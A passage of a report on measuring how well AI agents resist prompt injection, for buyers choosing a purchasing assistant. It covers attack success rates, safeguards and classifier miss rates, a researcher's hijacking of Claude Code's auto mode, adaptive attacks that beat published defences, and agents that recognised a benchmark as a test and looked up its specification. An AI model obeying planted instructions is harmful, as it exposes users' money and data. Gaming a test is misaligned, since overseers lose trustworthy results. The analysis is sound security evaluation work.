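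Limiting an agent's permissions measurably reduces successful attacks but can't prevent all of them. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues made an agent choose its tools before it read any outside content, which reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%. The restriction can't help when the legitimate task needs the same tools as the attack, which was the case in 17% of their cases. The purchasing assistant needs the payment tool, but it may not need to email strangers, and removing that permission would block the simplest way to leak the prices.

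### Safeguards, defaults and versions

A developer should report every rate both with and without safeguards. The rate with safeguards is closer to what a customer would experience, and comparing the two shows how much depends on the safeguards, which matters if the customer can disable them or an attacker bypasses them. In VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards reduced the attack success rate by the 200th attempt from 78.6% to 57.1%, a real gain but not one most buyers would rely on.

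Safeguards don't always improve every measure. In Anthropic's July coding test, filters on incoming content slightly lowered the attack success rate against Claude Mythos 5, from 0.45% of attempts to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded rose from eight to 11 out of 40. The rise may be due to chance. A buyer who saw only one of these measures would conclude that the filters had helped or done harm, depending on which one it was.

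"Safeguards on" should mean the default configuration, since most customers will change little. A test with an optional payment check switched on doesn't measure the risk to customers who don't turn it on. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran its security tests on American models in the configuration available to the public, although it had switched off some safeguards for its capability tests. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded files on its own servers, and warned that the results might differ for people who use the model through Z.ai's service. This warning is useful because a buyer can check which of the two setups applies to them.

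Each result also needs a version and a date. The model's name isn't enough, because OpenAI has two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol. Qi and colleagues recommend recording the versions of the model, its instructions, the software around its tools and the policy it follows. A change to any of them can alter the result.

Developers can rerun a smaller test after every update, and Dehghantanha suggests blocking a release if the unsafe action rate rises by more than two percentage points on any route of attack. That threshold is too loose for an agent that rarely acts unsafely, because its rate could rise fivefold, from 0.5% to 2.5%, and still pass. A limit on the relative increase would catch this if the test is large enough to measure such low rates.

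### One score or a profile for each use

People who measure agents disagree about whether to reduce security results to one comparable number. *FrontierBreach*, a leaderboard from the security company PromptArmor, ranks models by how often attacks on them succeed in realistic office work. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) covers AIRQ, a review of 100 agents already in use, under a headline stating that only 11% survive a single hostile document.

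A single score has advantages. A small firm with ten candidate products and no security specialist can use a ranking, but would probably not read ten system cards. A fixed score also stops developers from advertising only the surface where their product performs best. The experiments on complicated disclosure described earlier also support using a single score. Comparison is hard at present, and Shahriar and colleagues found no universally comparable metric in the research beyond the attack success rate.

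Qi and colleagues disagree. They want developers to set a separate standard for each intended use "rather than reporting a single global score", because the risk people can tolerate varies with the field and the agent's autonomy. Their argument is about when a developer should release an agent, but it also applies to buyers, whose uses vary just as much.

Suppose attacks on assistant A succeed 1% of the time through email and 20% through the browser, while for assistant B the rates are 6% and 4%. The averages are 10.5% and 5%, so B ranks first and looks about twice as safe. But the manufacturer will connect only a mailbox, and email attacks succeed one-sixth as often against A as against B. No single weighting of the two rates would suit every buyer, because a firm that researches suppliers on the web would be right to choose B.

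Much of the disagreement comes from confusing comparability with averaging. Two agents are comparable if testers ran the same attacks on both under the same conditions, even if the results are not averaged into one score. Buyers need a short profile with the same rows for every product, so that no developer can leave out a bad result. A single score computed from those rows would be fine for cutting ten candidates to three, but it is a poor basis for choosing among the three.

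### An invented results page

All the figures on the following page are invented. They illustrate what the purchasing assistant's developer could publish after one test, in enough detail for the manufacturer to use.

**INVENTED EXAMPLE: Purchasing assistant, version 3.2. Tested 2–13 November 2026.**

The configuration uses default settings, with the versions of the model, instructions and tools fixed throughout. One safeguard filters incoming email and attachments, and another checks payments. Staff must release every payment, but outgoing email needs no approval.

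*Attacker:* an outsider who can email the firm but can't see the assistant's instructions. Testers revised the attacks against this version.

Each row covers 40 scenarios, with 25 attempts per scenario, run once with safeguards off and once with them on. A wrong payment counts when the assistant prepares it, and a leak counts when the email is sent.

| Surface and harm | One attempt, safeguards off | One attempt, safeguards on | Within 5 attempts, on | Within 25 attempts, on |
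|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email text, wrong payment | 4.2% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 7.5% (3 of 40 scenarios) |
| Email text, prices leaked | 6.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 15.0% (6 of 40) |
| Attachment, wrong payment | 7.5% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 10.0% (4 of 40) |
| Attachment, prices leaked | 9.0% | 2.4% | 9.6% | 22.5% (9 of 40) |

| Other measure | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed without attack | 94% with safeguards off, 91% with them on (200 tasks) |
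| Tasks completed under attack, with no harmful side effects | 84% off, 87% on (4,000 runs each) |
| Legitimate actions wrongly blocked | 12 of 600 (2.0%) |
| Unsafe action rate, safeguards on | 1.9% of hostile runs, 0.5% of ordinary runs |
| Policy adherence rate, safeguards on | 99.6% of actions in hostile runs |
| Time to contain, from the first unsafe action | Median 38 minutes in 20 drills; 3 drills still undetected after 24 hours |
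| Most the permissions allow | 50 prepared payments a day of up to €20,000 each; all 1,400 contracts readable; email to any address |
| Not tested | Text that staff paste in, altered contract files, dishonest employees |

From this page, the manufacturer could see that leaks are its bigger problem, because they succeed more often than wrong payments and nobody checks outgoing email. It could allow the assistant to email only the addresses of known suppliers and ask the developer to repeat the tests in the two rows on leaked prices with that restriction in place.

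## When does a published metric mislead?

Even an honestly measured metric can mislead readers who apply it to attacks, versions or harms that the test didn't include. For example, in a 2026 test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, none of the 720 attack attempts succeeded.

### The auto mode test

Claude Code originally asked the user for approval before running most commands or changing files. Auto mode replaces most of these requests with the filter and action check described earlier. The action check is a second model (the classifier) that blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports several tests of auto mode, including one that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs.

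Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. An attack counted as successful if it led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. The test with 129 browser scenarios in the Opus 5 system card was separate, but neither test had a successful attack in auto mode.

| Agent and setting | Attack success rate |
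|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) | 0% |
| Claude Code, permission checks off (average) | 0.09% |
| OpenAI's Codex, Auto-review mode (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 5.83% |
| OpenAI's Codex, Full Access mode (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 19.03% |

The second row changes what we can conclude from the first. If the 0.09% average covers the same three Claude models, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to stop. The result is good evidence that the models resist these particular attacks, but weak evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

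The rates are probably low partly because the attacks were developed on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. If anything, this should have favoured OpenAI, since such attacks may work better on another Claude model than on GPT-5.6 Sol. But Trajectory Labs connected both agents to the browser through its own software, so the test left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension.

### How much can zero successes show?

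No finite test can establish that the true attack success rate is zero. It can only give an upper limit. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 720 attempts, the limit is about 0.42%, or one success in 240 attempts. But Trajectory Labs ran the same 72 scenarios ten times each, and an attack that fails once in a scenario will often fail there again. If repeat runs added no information, n would be 72 and the limit about 4.1%.

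Statisticians handle cases in between with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If ρ is 0.5, the 720 runs provide as much information as about 131 independent runs, and the limit is about 2.3%.

Nobody can estimate ρ from a test in which every run had the same outcome. But ρ can be large, as in Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5, where all the successes came from one scenario. The 4.1% limit is therefore safer for a buyer to use. Counting all three Claude models doesn't help much, because they faced the same 72 scenarios.

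Ten runs can also miss an attack that rarely works. An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all ten times. Trajectory Labs would have needed 299 different scenarios with no successful attacks to bring the cautious limit down to 1%.

Both limits also assume that the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks an agent will face. No complete list of attacks exists to sample from, and a real attacker looks for whatever works. The limits therefore apply only to attacks like those in the test.

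### An attack outside the set

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. He also named a kind of attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. A few weeks earlier, Cat Wu of Anthropic had told him that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack".

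Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported success rates of 60% to 80% against Opus 5 in auto mode with an attack outside the tested set, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. He ran each of three variants five times.

Five runs give a very rough estimate of an attack's success rate. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 15% to 95%, and with four it is about 28% to 99%. Pooling the three variants would narrow the range somewhat, but it would treat them as one attack. Rates of 60% to 80% imply 10 or 11 successes in 15 runs, and an interval of about 38% to 92% covers both possibilities. Rehberger called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

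The experiment is small, but it shows that an attacker can beat auto mode. If the true success rate for this attack were 4.1%, fewer than one in 1,000 such experiments would produce three or more successes in five runs. This result doesn't contradict Trajectory Labs's, because neither confidence limit applied to this attack.

Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, accepted a reader's point that Rehberger's attack was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never obeyed malicious instructions from the website. If so, an agent could have a perfect score on prompt injection and still let an attacker take over its user's computer. In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's attempt. A developer who only counted blocked actions could have recorded that block as a success for auto mode.

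Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was as designed. In his paraphrase, the company described auto mode as a convenience feature with "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". This fits a caveat near the end of Anthropic's August article that auto mode does not eliminate risk and that people should review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It is harder to reconcile with Wu's remark. A buyer who saw only the 0% would expect more protection than Anthropic says it offers.

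### One classifier, several miss rates

Anthropic's other tests show that the classifier makes mistakes. In one study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and the researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The classifier blocked 937 of these commands and missed the other 11%. In a separate test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, it missed 7% of synthetic attacks even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported a 17% miss rate on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had asked for.

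These rates are compatible with the 0% result because the tests measured different things. Trajectory Labs counted complete attacks, which had to make the model attempt a harmful action before the classifier had anything to block. The other tests gave harmful actions directly to the classifier.

Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards gives their combined failure rate only if they fail independently. If attacks fool the model 0.09% of the time and the classifier misses 11% of the resulting actions, the product is about one successful attack in 10,000. But an attacker who knows about both safeguards can look for a sequence of steps that looks harmless enough to get past both, and the combined rate could then be far higher. Buyers therefore have reason to be wary of any vendor that multiplies the failure rates of its safeguards.

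### Static tests and adaptive attackers

A static test set contains attacks that testers chose before seeing how the defence behaves, whereas an adaptive attacker studies the defence and revises the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own rules). Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The new attacks were adapted to each defence and used considerable computing power, and they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The paper also reports a competition in which more than 500 human participants did better still.

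The defences protected older models, and few ordinary attackers would put in as much effort, so the 90% rate is not a forecast for an agent on sale in late 2026. The more durable finding is that a near-zero rate on a static test was almost no guide to how well a defence would perform against a serious attack.

CAISI's January 2025 result supports the same conclusion. A newly developed attack raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. CAISI worked with testers from its British counterpart, who developed attacks on some of AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, and then measured those attacks on other tasks from the same office. The higher rate therefore came from attacks that worked on tasks the testers had not practised on.

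The gap has not closed for newer models. Gray Swan's stronger automated attacker succeeded in 90.93% of its coding attempts against Opus 5. Human attackers have had lower success rates, but participants in the public competition behind Gray Swan's IPI benchmark still hijacked all 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Those rates understate how often the agents obeyed an attacker, because an attack also had to meet extra conditions to count, such as hiding what it had done from the user.

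The auto mode test falls between static and adaptive. Its attacks were adapted to Opus 4.7, but nobody revised them after seeing what auto mode blocked. Apollo's test was closer to a real contest between attacker and defender. Apollo shared attacks that worked, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had initially missed 12% of the unseen attacks, its miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks before the changes, it would have missed about 7.8% of them afterward.

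That retest, though, did not include new attacks designed against the stronger classifier. Apollo would have had to study the classifier and design such attacks to find out how well it resists an adaptive attacker. Static tests are still useful for checking whether an update has brought back an old weakness, and they are easy enough to run on every release, but they are poor evidence that an attacker will fail.

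### When the judge is wrong

Many testers use a language model to decide whether each attack succeeded. Its mistakes matter most when the true rate is low. Suppose the judge recognises a share s of real successes and wrongly counts a share f of failures as successes. The measured rate is then:

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If attacks on the purchasing assistant succeed 0.5% of the time, and the judge correctly identifies 90% of successes but mislabels 1% of failures as successes, the measured rate is about 1.4%. That is nearly three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of the recorded successes are failed attacks.

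The opposite mistake, missing a real success, is more dangerous when the result is zero, because a judge that misses every success will always produce that result. The developer can check for this by having people read a random sample of the runs that the judge marked as failures, but this takes a lot of reading. If people read 300 such runs and found no missed successes, the 95% upper limit on the share of missed successes among all runs marked as failures would still be about 1%, more than twice the 0.42% limit for 720 independent attempts.

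A test can also count an ordinary error as an attack. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of an agent that searches programs for flaws. The agent's own code crashes, and the grader, which checks only for a crash, credits the agent with finding a flaw that it created. Similarly, a grader that counted every wrong payment as a hijacking would include the purchasing assistant's own mistakes. Running the same tasks without an attack would show how many of these mistakes to expect.

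Anthropic also used a model to grade real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. If the grader had wrongly marked 2% of harmless sessions in both groups, the true rates would be about 4.4% and 0.4%, and auto mode's advantage would be larger than it looks. If the grader was more lenient towards auto mode, the advantage would be smaller. The article gives no error rate for the grader, so readers can't tell whether either happened. Anthropic also didn't assign users to the two modes at random, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

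### Test data in training and changes after testing

Models can learn a public test in training. AgentDojo's tasks and attacks have been online since 2024, so a newer model might recognise them and resist the attacks without being any better at resisting new ones. One way to check is to plant canaries, unique strings of text, in the test data. If a model can reproduce a canary, it has probably seen the test. Abdelnabi's team suspects that even learning the usual format of a test could raise a model's score, and canaries in the test wouldn't detect that.

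Keeping scenarios secret from the developer, as Trajectory Labs did, gives better protection. It works best the first time, because a developer that sees detailed results can tune its next version to the same scenarios. The agent may also realise it is being tested. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe agents that worked on a difficult web-search benchmark for so long that they recognised it as a test and searched online for its specification. An agent that recognised a security test might be more careful with planted instructions than in normal use, although that example doesn't show this.

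Test results also go out of date when the agent changes. Trajectory Labs tested version 2.1.205 of Claude Code. Anthropic's *Changelog* records that version 2.1.251 fixed a flaw that could let the agent's file tools read or write outside the location approved by the permission check. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode has been the default starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, both for terminal sessions and for VS Code, a popular code editor. Fable 5.2 has also replaced Fable 5. Later versions may well be more secure, but the July result can't show that. Competitors' products change too, and Anthropic noted that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the article came out.

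Readers may also apply a result to products that nobody tested. In October, Anthropic added a note to the top of its August article announcing that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on three of its plans. The note says the data below it are only for Claude Code. Someone who missed that sentence could easily apply the 0% to an app that reads email.

### Can anyone confirm a claim of security?

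Cormac Herley of Microsoft argued in *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) that one successful attack can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. Failing to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists. Rehberger showed in only a few runs that auto mode can fail, but even 720,000 runs by Trajectory Labs would not have shown that it is secure.

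Herley's second, less noticed conclusion is that if nobody can observe that a system is secure, nobody can refute the claim that a particular protection is necessary for security. A system that lacks the protection and has never been broken into may just have been lucky. New attacks keep giving people reasons to add protections, but no observation justifies removing one, and people have no systematic way to rank those they already have.

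The first argument refutes the statement "auto mode is secure", but not narrower claims such as "Fewer than 4.1% of attacks like these succeed against this version", which further testing could contradict. Such a claim may be true but of little use, since attackers don't restrict themselves to attacks like these. That is a serious objection to treating an attack success rate as a customer's probability of being hacked. It is a weaker objection to comparisons, because a product against which old attacks succeed in 19% of attempts has a known weakness whatever attackers try next.

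Metrics can also help with Herley's second problem. Many people regard human approval as an essential safeguard. No test can prove that it is unnecessary, but we can compare it with an alternative. In the study of 1,053 testers, people refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for the classifier. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the owner of the code might look more carefully. Even so, these rates are a reason to rank the classifier above routine approval for this kind of command, and for the manufacturer to test whether its accounts staff notice a bad payment in a long batch.

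A security claim can account for the attacker's freedom by stating a budget. Abdelnabi's team proposes this for the environments in which testers run agents. Testers would treat an environment as effectively secure, though not guaranteed to be, if an agent told to cheat spent, say, $10,000 without breaking into it. The purchasing assistant's developer could similarly report that skilled attackers, free to try anything an outside emailer could do, spent €10,000 on version 3.2 without obtaining a wrong payment. Anyone who obtained one for €9,000 would refute that claim.

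## How does missing evidence affect procurement?

A buyer without a security metric still has to decide whether to buy an agent, what to let it do and how closely to watch it. The usual substitutes, such as certificates and documents about the underlying model, don't measure the agent's security. Surveys suggest that security worries slow many agent projects, but nobody seems to have measured how much of the delay comes from missing vendor results.

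### What the manufacturer would do with a number

Suppose that outsiders send the manufacturer 20 malicious emails a year, that each email has the same independent chance of hijacking the purchasing assistant, and that a compromise costs €20,000 on average. These figures and the two attack success rates below are invented.

| | Attack success rate of 0.2% | Attack success rate of 8.5% |
|---|---|---|
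| Chance of at least one compromise in a year | 4% | 83% |
| Expected compromises in a year | 0.04 | 1.7 |
| Expected yearly loss | €800 | €34,000 |

The first row uses the formula for success within k attempts: 1 − 0.998^20 is about 0.04, and 1 − 0.915^20 is about 0.83.

Suppose the firm could pay a second person €10,000 a year to check the assistant's work, which would prevent half the losses. The check would save €17,000 at the 8.5% rate, which justifies the expense, but only €400 at the 0.2% rate. An insurance policy that covered every loss for €5,000 a year would also be good value at the higher rate and poor value at the lower one. A manufacturer that knows neither rate has no evidence for deciding whether to buy the check or the policy, and an insurer would have the same trouble setting the premium.

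The 83% figure is too high if many of the emails are near copies of one another, although the expected loss stays the same. The number of emails is also a guess. If attackers sent 200 a year, even the 0.2% rate would give a 33% chance of at least one compromise. A published rate therefore supplies only one of the two inputs, the one the developer can measure.

### From shortlist to renewal

The manufacturer wants to cut ten candidate assistants to three. To compare their security, it needs success rates for attacks by email, measured the same way for each product. It is more likely to find prices, feature lists, customer reviews and perhaps a performance score. For example, the software review site G2 ran HubSpot's customer service agent through 50 tasks four times. G2's *HubSpot Breeze Customer Agent* gives an average of 18.5 tasks passed and a separate score of 69% for "policy compliance".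 G2 uses the second figure to describe the quality of the agent's replies, but a hurried reader could mistake it for a security result.

Buyers next send a security questionnaire, which they use to find a reason to reject a product. A developer can truthfully answer "yes" to "Do you protect against prompt injection?" whether its filter stops 99% of attacks or 10%. VentureBeat advises buyers to ask every vendor for attack success rates by surface, and to penalize vendors in their risk scores for missing data on repeated attempts. This is good advice, and it gives developers a reason to disclose. But if all ten developers leave the answer blank, they get the same penalty, which doesn't help the manufacturer choose between them.

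The two sides decide in the contract who pays if an attack succeeds. If they had a measured attack success rate, they could agree on how much risk the product carries and price it, but without one they tend to rely on general promises of reasonable security. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, describes agent security as a responsibility shared by developers, deployers, outside service providers and users. That fairly describes how agents work, but a manufacturer that accepts its share without a measured rate doesn't know how much risk it has taken on.

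A pilot is supposed to show whether the assistant is ready for the whole purchasing department. If the manufacturer uses the assistant normally for 30 days, it should expect one or two malicious emails. Even at the 8.5% rate, about 87% of such pilots would end without a compromise, so a month without one is almost no evidence that the assistant is secure.

Someone senior then approves the assistant's permissions and decides which actions need a person's consent. To decide this, the approver needs separate rates for wrong payments and leaks. Without them, the approver may rely on general confidence, and executives seem to have more of that than their staff. Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts* describes a Ponemon Institute survey of 1,878 IT and security practitioners, sponsored by the software company OpenText. In the survey, 65% of top executives said their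 organisations had tools or processes for responding to misuse that causes data leaks and prompt injection, compared with 35% of staff and technicians. The survey doesn't show which group was right, but relying on the executives' answer alone would be risky.

At renewal, the manufacturer needs a new result for the current version, and preferably one for a competitor. If these are missing, its own history can provide some evidence. The chance of a year without a compromise is 96% at the lower rate and 17% at the higher one, so a clean year is evidence for the lower rate. This only works if the manufacturer would notice a compromise, which is doubtful for leaked contract prices.

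Buyers say they care about security during procurement. In Okta's *Survey* (2026), 98% of 150 IT and security decision-makers said they would consider controls on AI agents when renewing software, though only 17% called them a significant requirement. Okta, which commissioned the survey, sells identity and access software. The survey asked about features for controlling agents, and a product can have all of those features without any test of how well they work.

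### What certificates and penetration tests establish

Certificates and penetration tests are the most common substitutes for a security metric, but both can be genuine without measuring resistance to prompt injection.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open about prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | An independent auditor examined the company's controls for security and often for other areas, such as confidentiality. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period. | How often the agent obeys planted instructions |
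| ISO 27001 certificate | The company has a management system for identifying and treating information security risks. | Whether the company treats prompt injection as one of those risks, and how well the treatment works |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company has a management system for AI, with processes for assessing its risks and impacts. | The agent's attack success rate, for which the standard sets no maximum |
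| Penetration test | Testers tried to break into an agreed set of systems for a limited time and reported the flaws they found. | Anything outside the agreed scope, and usually the success rate |

The first three concern how a company is run, but they still matter to the manufacturer because attackers can steal data from an AI product without manipulating its model. In August 2025, attackers used stolen access tokens for Drift, an AI chatbot from the company Salesloft, to take data from connected systems. Some HubSpot customers were among those affected, according to HubSpot's *Trust Center*, a website where the company publishes security documents and notices. Good control of credentials reduces this kind of risk, and auditors check for it, but they don't normally test how the product responds to a hostile email.

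A penetration test comes closer to supplying the missing evidence, provided the testers attack the agent itself. HackerOne's *From Guardrails to Proof*, which advertises the company's own service, describes testing how retrieved data changes the agent's behaviour, whether limits on tools hold under attack, and what happens over many turns of conversation. A test of the vendor's login page and servers could also be called a penetration test without covering any of this.

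Tests of the whole agent can find problems that a developer's own review missed. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, found serious weaknesses in two proprietary agent products despite formal review, and concluded that user approval is not a reliable security boundary. Two products are too few to show how common such weaknesses are, but the findings are enough to make developer review alone a poor answer on a procurement questionnaire.

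Buyers often see only a summary of a test. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (November 2026), which covers its Agentforce agents, states that it leaves out vulnerabilities and findings. It is meant to show which tests were performed and on what, and it refers readers to the SOC 2 report for an outside assessment of how Salesforce handles flaws. A buyer can learn from the two documents that Salesforce tests Agentforce and has a process for fixing flaws, but neither is designed to show how often attacks on Agentforce succeed.

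### HubSpot Breeze

Staufer and colleagues name Packetlabs as Breeze's penetration tester but found no method or results for the test. Two of the compliance certifications they list, GDPR and HIPAA, are privacy laws.

HubSpot offers more than that to buyers who ask. In autumn 2025, before the Index's cutoff, it announced an attestation for a third-party penetration test of its web application, "including the LLMs that power HubSpot's AI features". According to the announcement, the document covers the test's scope, methods and key findings, and what HubSpot did about them. Customers can open restricted documents in the Trust Center after confirming their email address, and anyone else can after accepting a non-disclosure agreement online. The Index isn't necessarily wrong, because its researchers used public information. But the manufacturer could probably read the attestation the same day,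 so "no published results" is a poor reason for it to stop looking.

The attestation may still not contain the number the manufacturer wants. The announcement mentions no success rate, and testing the models behind Breeze is not necessarily the same as testing a Breeze agent with a mailbox and permission to act. Knowing that Packetlabs did the testing doesn't help much either. Packetlabs has published an account of work for HubSpot, but it describes a different, though useful, exercise in which testers started from a compromised device and tried to move through the company's infrastructure.

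HubSpot's public pages about Breeze contain no measured results. HubSpot's *Breeze Agents* covers 14 agents and lists the same three sets of guidance for each: a risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and a checklist and a list of common risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. HubSpot's *Content Generation* is more detailed and names two specific controls for Breeze agents: model providers don't retain customers' data, and they don't train on it. HubSpot makes similar assurances about encryption and access on its general AI page. All of these are relevant to privacy, but a model can still follow an instruction in a stranger's email even if its provider retains no data.

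The one claim about the missing result comes from *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, a profile by the security vendor Adversa AI. It reports that Packetlabs rated the overall risk as low but found that prompt injection was "not fully remediated". The profile cites the AI Agent Index for this, not the test report, so the claim is unconfirmed. It also gives two different overall scores for Breeze, 4.01 and 2.93. The manufacturer shouldn't reject Breeze on this basis, but it could reasonably ask HubSpot whether the finding is accurate and what has changed since.

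Adversa AI also lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 among the models Breeze uses, while Staufer's team recorded only OpenAI models. If Adversa AI is right, a buyer relying on the Index could read the wrong company's system card.

### What buyers report

Two surveys besides those from Okta and Ponemon are relevant to how buyers behave. *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a survey from Apono, which sells access management software. The other survey is NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026*. Its sample size comes from *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2025). Every survey sponsor sells software or services whose sales benefit from concern about security.

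| Survey | Respondents | Sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta | 150 IT and security decision-makers | Okta | 69% said security concerns were slowing adoption of agents |
| Ponemon Institute | 1,878 IT and security practitioners | OpenText | 43% gave a lack of proper risk and security controls as a reason not to adopt agents |
| Apono | 250 senior security professionals at organisations with at least 250 employees | Apono | 98% said security and data concerns had slowed projects, added reviews or narrowed their scope |
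| NeuralTrust | More than 160 security leaders | NeuralTrust | 65% monitored agents' activity, but few ran red-team tests |

The 98% looks more dramatic than it is because it combines 77% who reported moderate slowdowns or extra scrutiny with 21% who reported significant delays or reduced scope. An extra review meeting would be enough to put a project in the larger group.

The surveys are decent evidence that security concerns delay agent projects, but weak evidence that missing vendor metrics cause those delays. The Ponemon respondents, for instance, were describing controls that their own organisations lacked. Better disclosure might even delay some purchases, since a buyer who learned that a product had an 8.5% attack success rate might well decide against it, and that delay would be a benefit.

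There is less evidence for other effects. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model could falsely reassure buyers, but there seems to be no study of how many buyers they have misled. Researchers could study this fairly cheaply by giving some purchasing staff a model's system card and others test results for the finished agent, then asking both groups how risky the product is. Public bodies also seem to have published no accounts of how missing results affected their purchase of an agent.

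At least one case suggests that customers are repeating each other's tests. When HubSpot introduced Anthropic's Claude across its organisation, it brought in the security company PromptArmor to assess the risks. PromptArmor's *HubSpot Claude Implementation Case Study* credits this work with avoiding what "could have been a months-long evaluation bottleneck". PromptArmor is praising its own service, however, and nobody knows how long the evaluation would otherwise have taken. The choice of product is more informative, because Anthropic publishes more security results than most developers, yet HubSpot still wanted its own assessment of the connectors and add-ons it planned to use.

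Customers would still need to do some testing if developers published their results, but they could skip the tests that are the same for everyone. If 50 customers each paid €15,000 to run the same basic attacks on the same default configuration, they would spend €750,000 on tests the developer could have run once. Most small firms would skip these tests, which would plausibly put them at a disadvantage. This disadvantage hasn't been measured, and Apono's survey couldn't have detected it among the smallest firms because it excluded organisations with fewer than 250 employees.

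### Can buyers manage without the vendor's results?

For some uses, missing security metrics don't matter much. A buyer that could tolerate an attack success rate of 100% doesn't need to know the true rate. It can assume the agent will obey attackers, restrict the agent's permissions accordingly, and run its own pilot.

The manufacturer could get close to that position. It could let the assistant read supplier emails and prepare payments, but only to accounts on file and only up to the amount of a matching purchase order. The assistant would not be able to edit the account records or the purchase orders. The manufacturer could also remove outgoing email and any other route for data to leave. A hijacked assistant could then still prepare a payment too early or write a misleading summary, but it couldn't pay a stranger or send out contract prices. The restrictions have to be exact. For example,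 allowing email to known suppliers would still let a dishonest supplier obtain a competitor's prices.

Controls for pausing or stopping agents also have to exist in the product. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but none for Breeze and three others that act autonomously. On some enterprise platforms, the only option is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. Breeze does use tool permissions and user roles to limit what its agents can reach, and its focus on internal databases and tools reduces their effect on the outside world.

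When an assistant is restricted, staff have to do the work it no longer does. Suppose removing its payment tool and outgoing email would prevent every loss in the earlier example, but add 12 hours of staff work a week. At €40 an hour over 50 weeks, that comes to €24,000 a year. Spending this much is sensible at the 8.5% rate, where the manufacturer would avoid €34,000 in losses, but at 0.2% it would avoid only €800.

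The AI Now Institute, a US research group, makes a stronger objection. It argues that deployers can reduce the risk by limiting an agent's autonomy but will struggle to fully resolve problems that come from the model's design. It advises against using agents in safety-critical and national security work. The argument is strong where a single failure could kill someone, because an agent with enough permissions to be useful may also have enough to cause unacceptable harm. It is less persuasive for purchasing, where the manufacturer can cap its losses and recover from many mistakes.

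Running its own pilot would also help the manufacturer, provided the pilot includes attacks. VentureBeat recommends commissioning independent red-team tests before deployment and comparing vendors' claims with the results for 30 days before expanding. Unlike a vendor's test, such a pilot uses the manufacturer's real mailbox connection, permissions and approval steps.

A small test can reveal that a product is weak, but confirming that it is strong takes a much larger one. If 34 different planted emails all failed, the manufacturer could reject an 8.5% success rate with 95% confidence, using the same calculation as for Claude Code's zero successes. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.2%, it would need 1,497 emails with no success. At half an hour per email and €100 an hour for a specialist, the first test would cost €1,700. The second would cost about €75,000, more than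 two years of expected losses at the 8.5% rate.

Both calculations assume that the test emails are as good as the ones real attackers would send. If a firm's IT manager writes 34 obvious ones, the firm learns very little. If it hires a specialist, it has to decide whether to pay again after each major update. For a small manufacturer, the €1,700 test with tight permissions is probably the best choice. The manufacturer would then loosen the permissions only if the developer ran the larger test and the result justified doing so. The developer can spread the cost of that test across all its customers.

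## Can outside tests and incident reports fill the gap?

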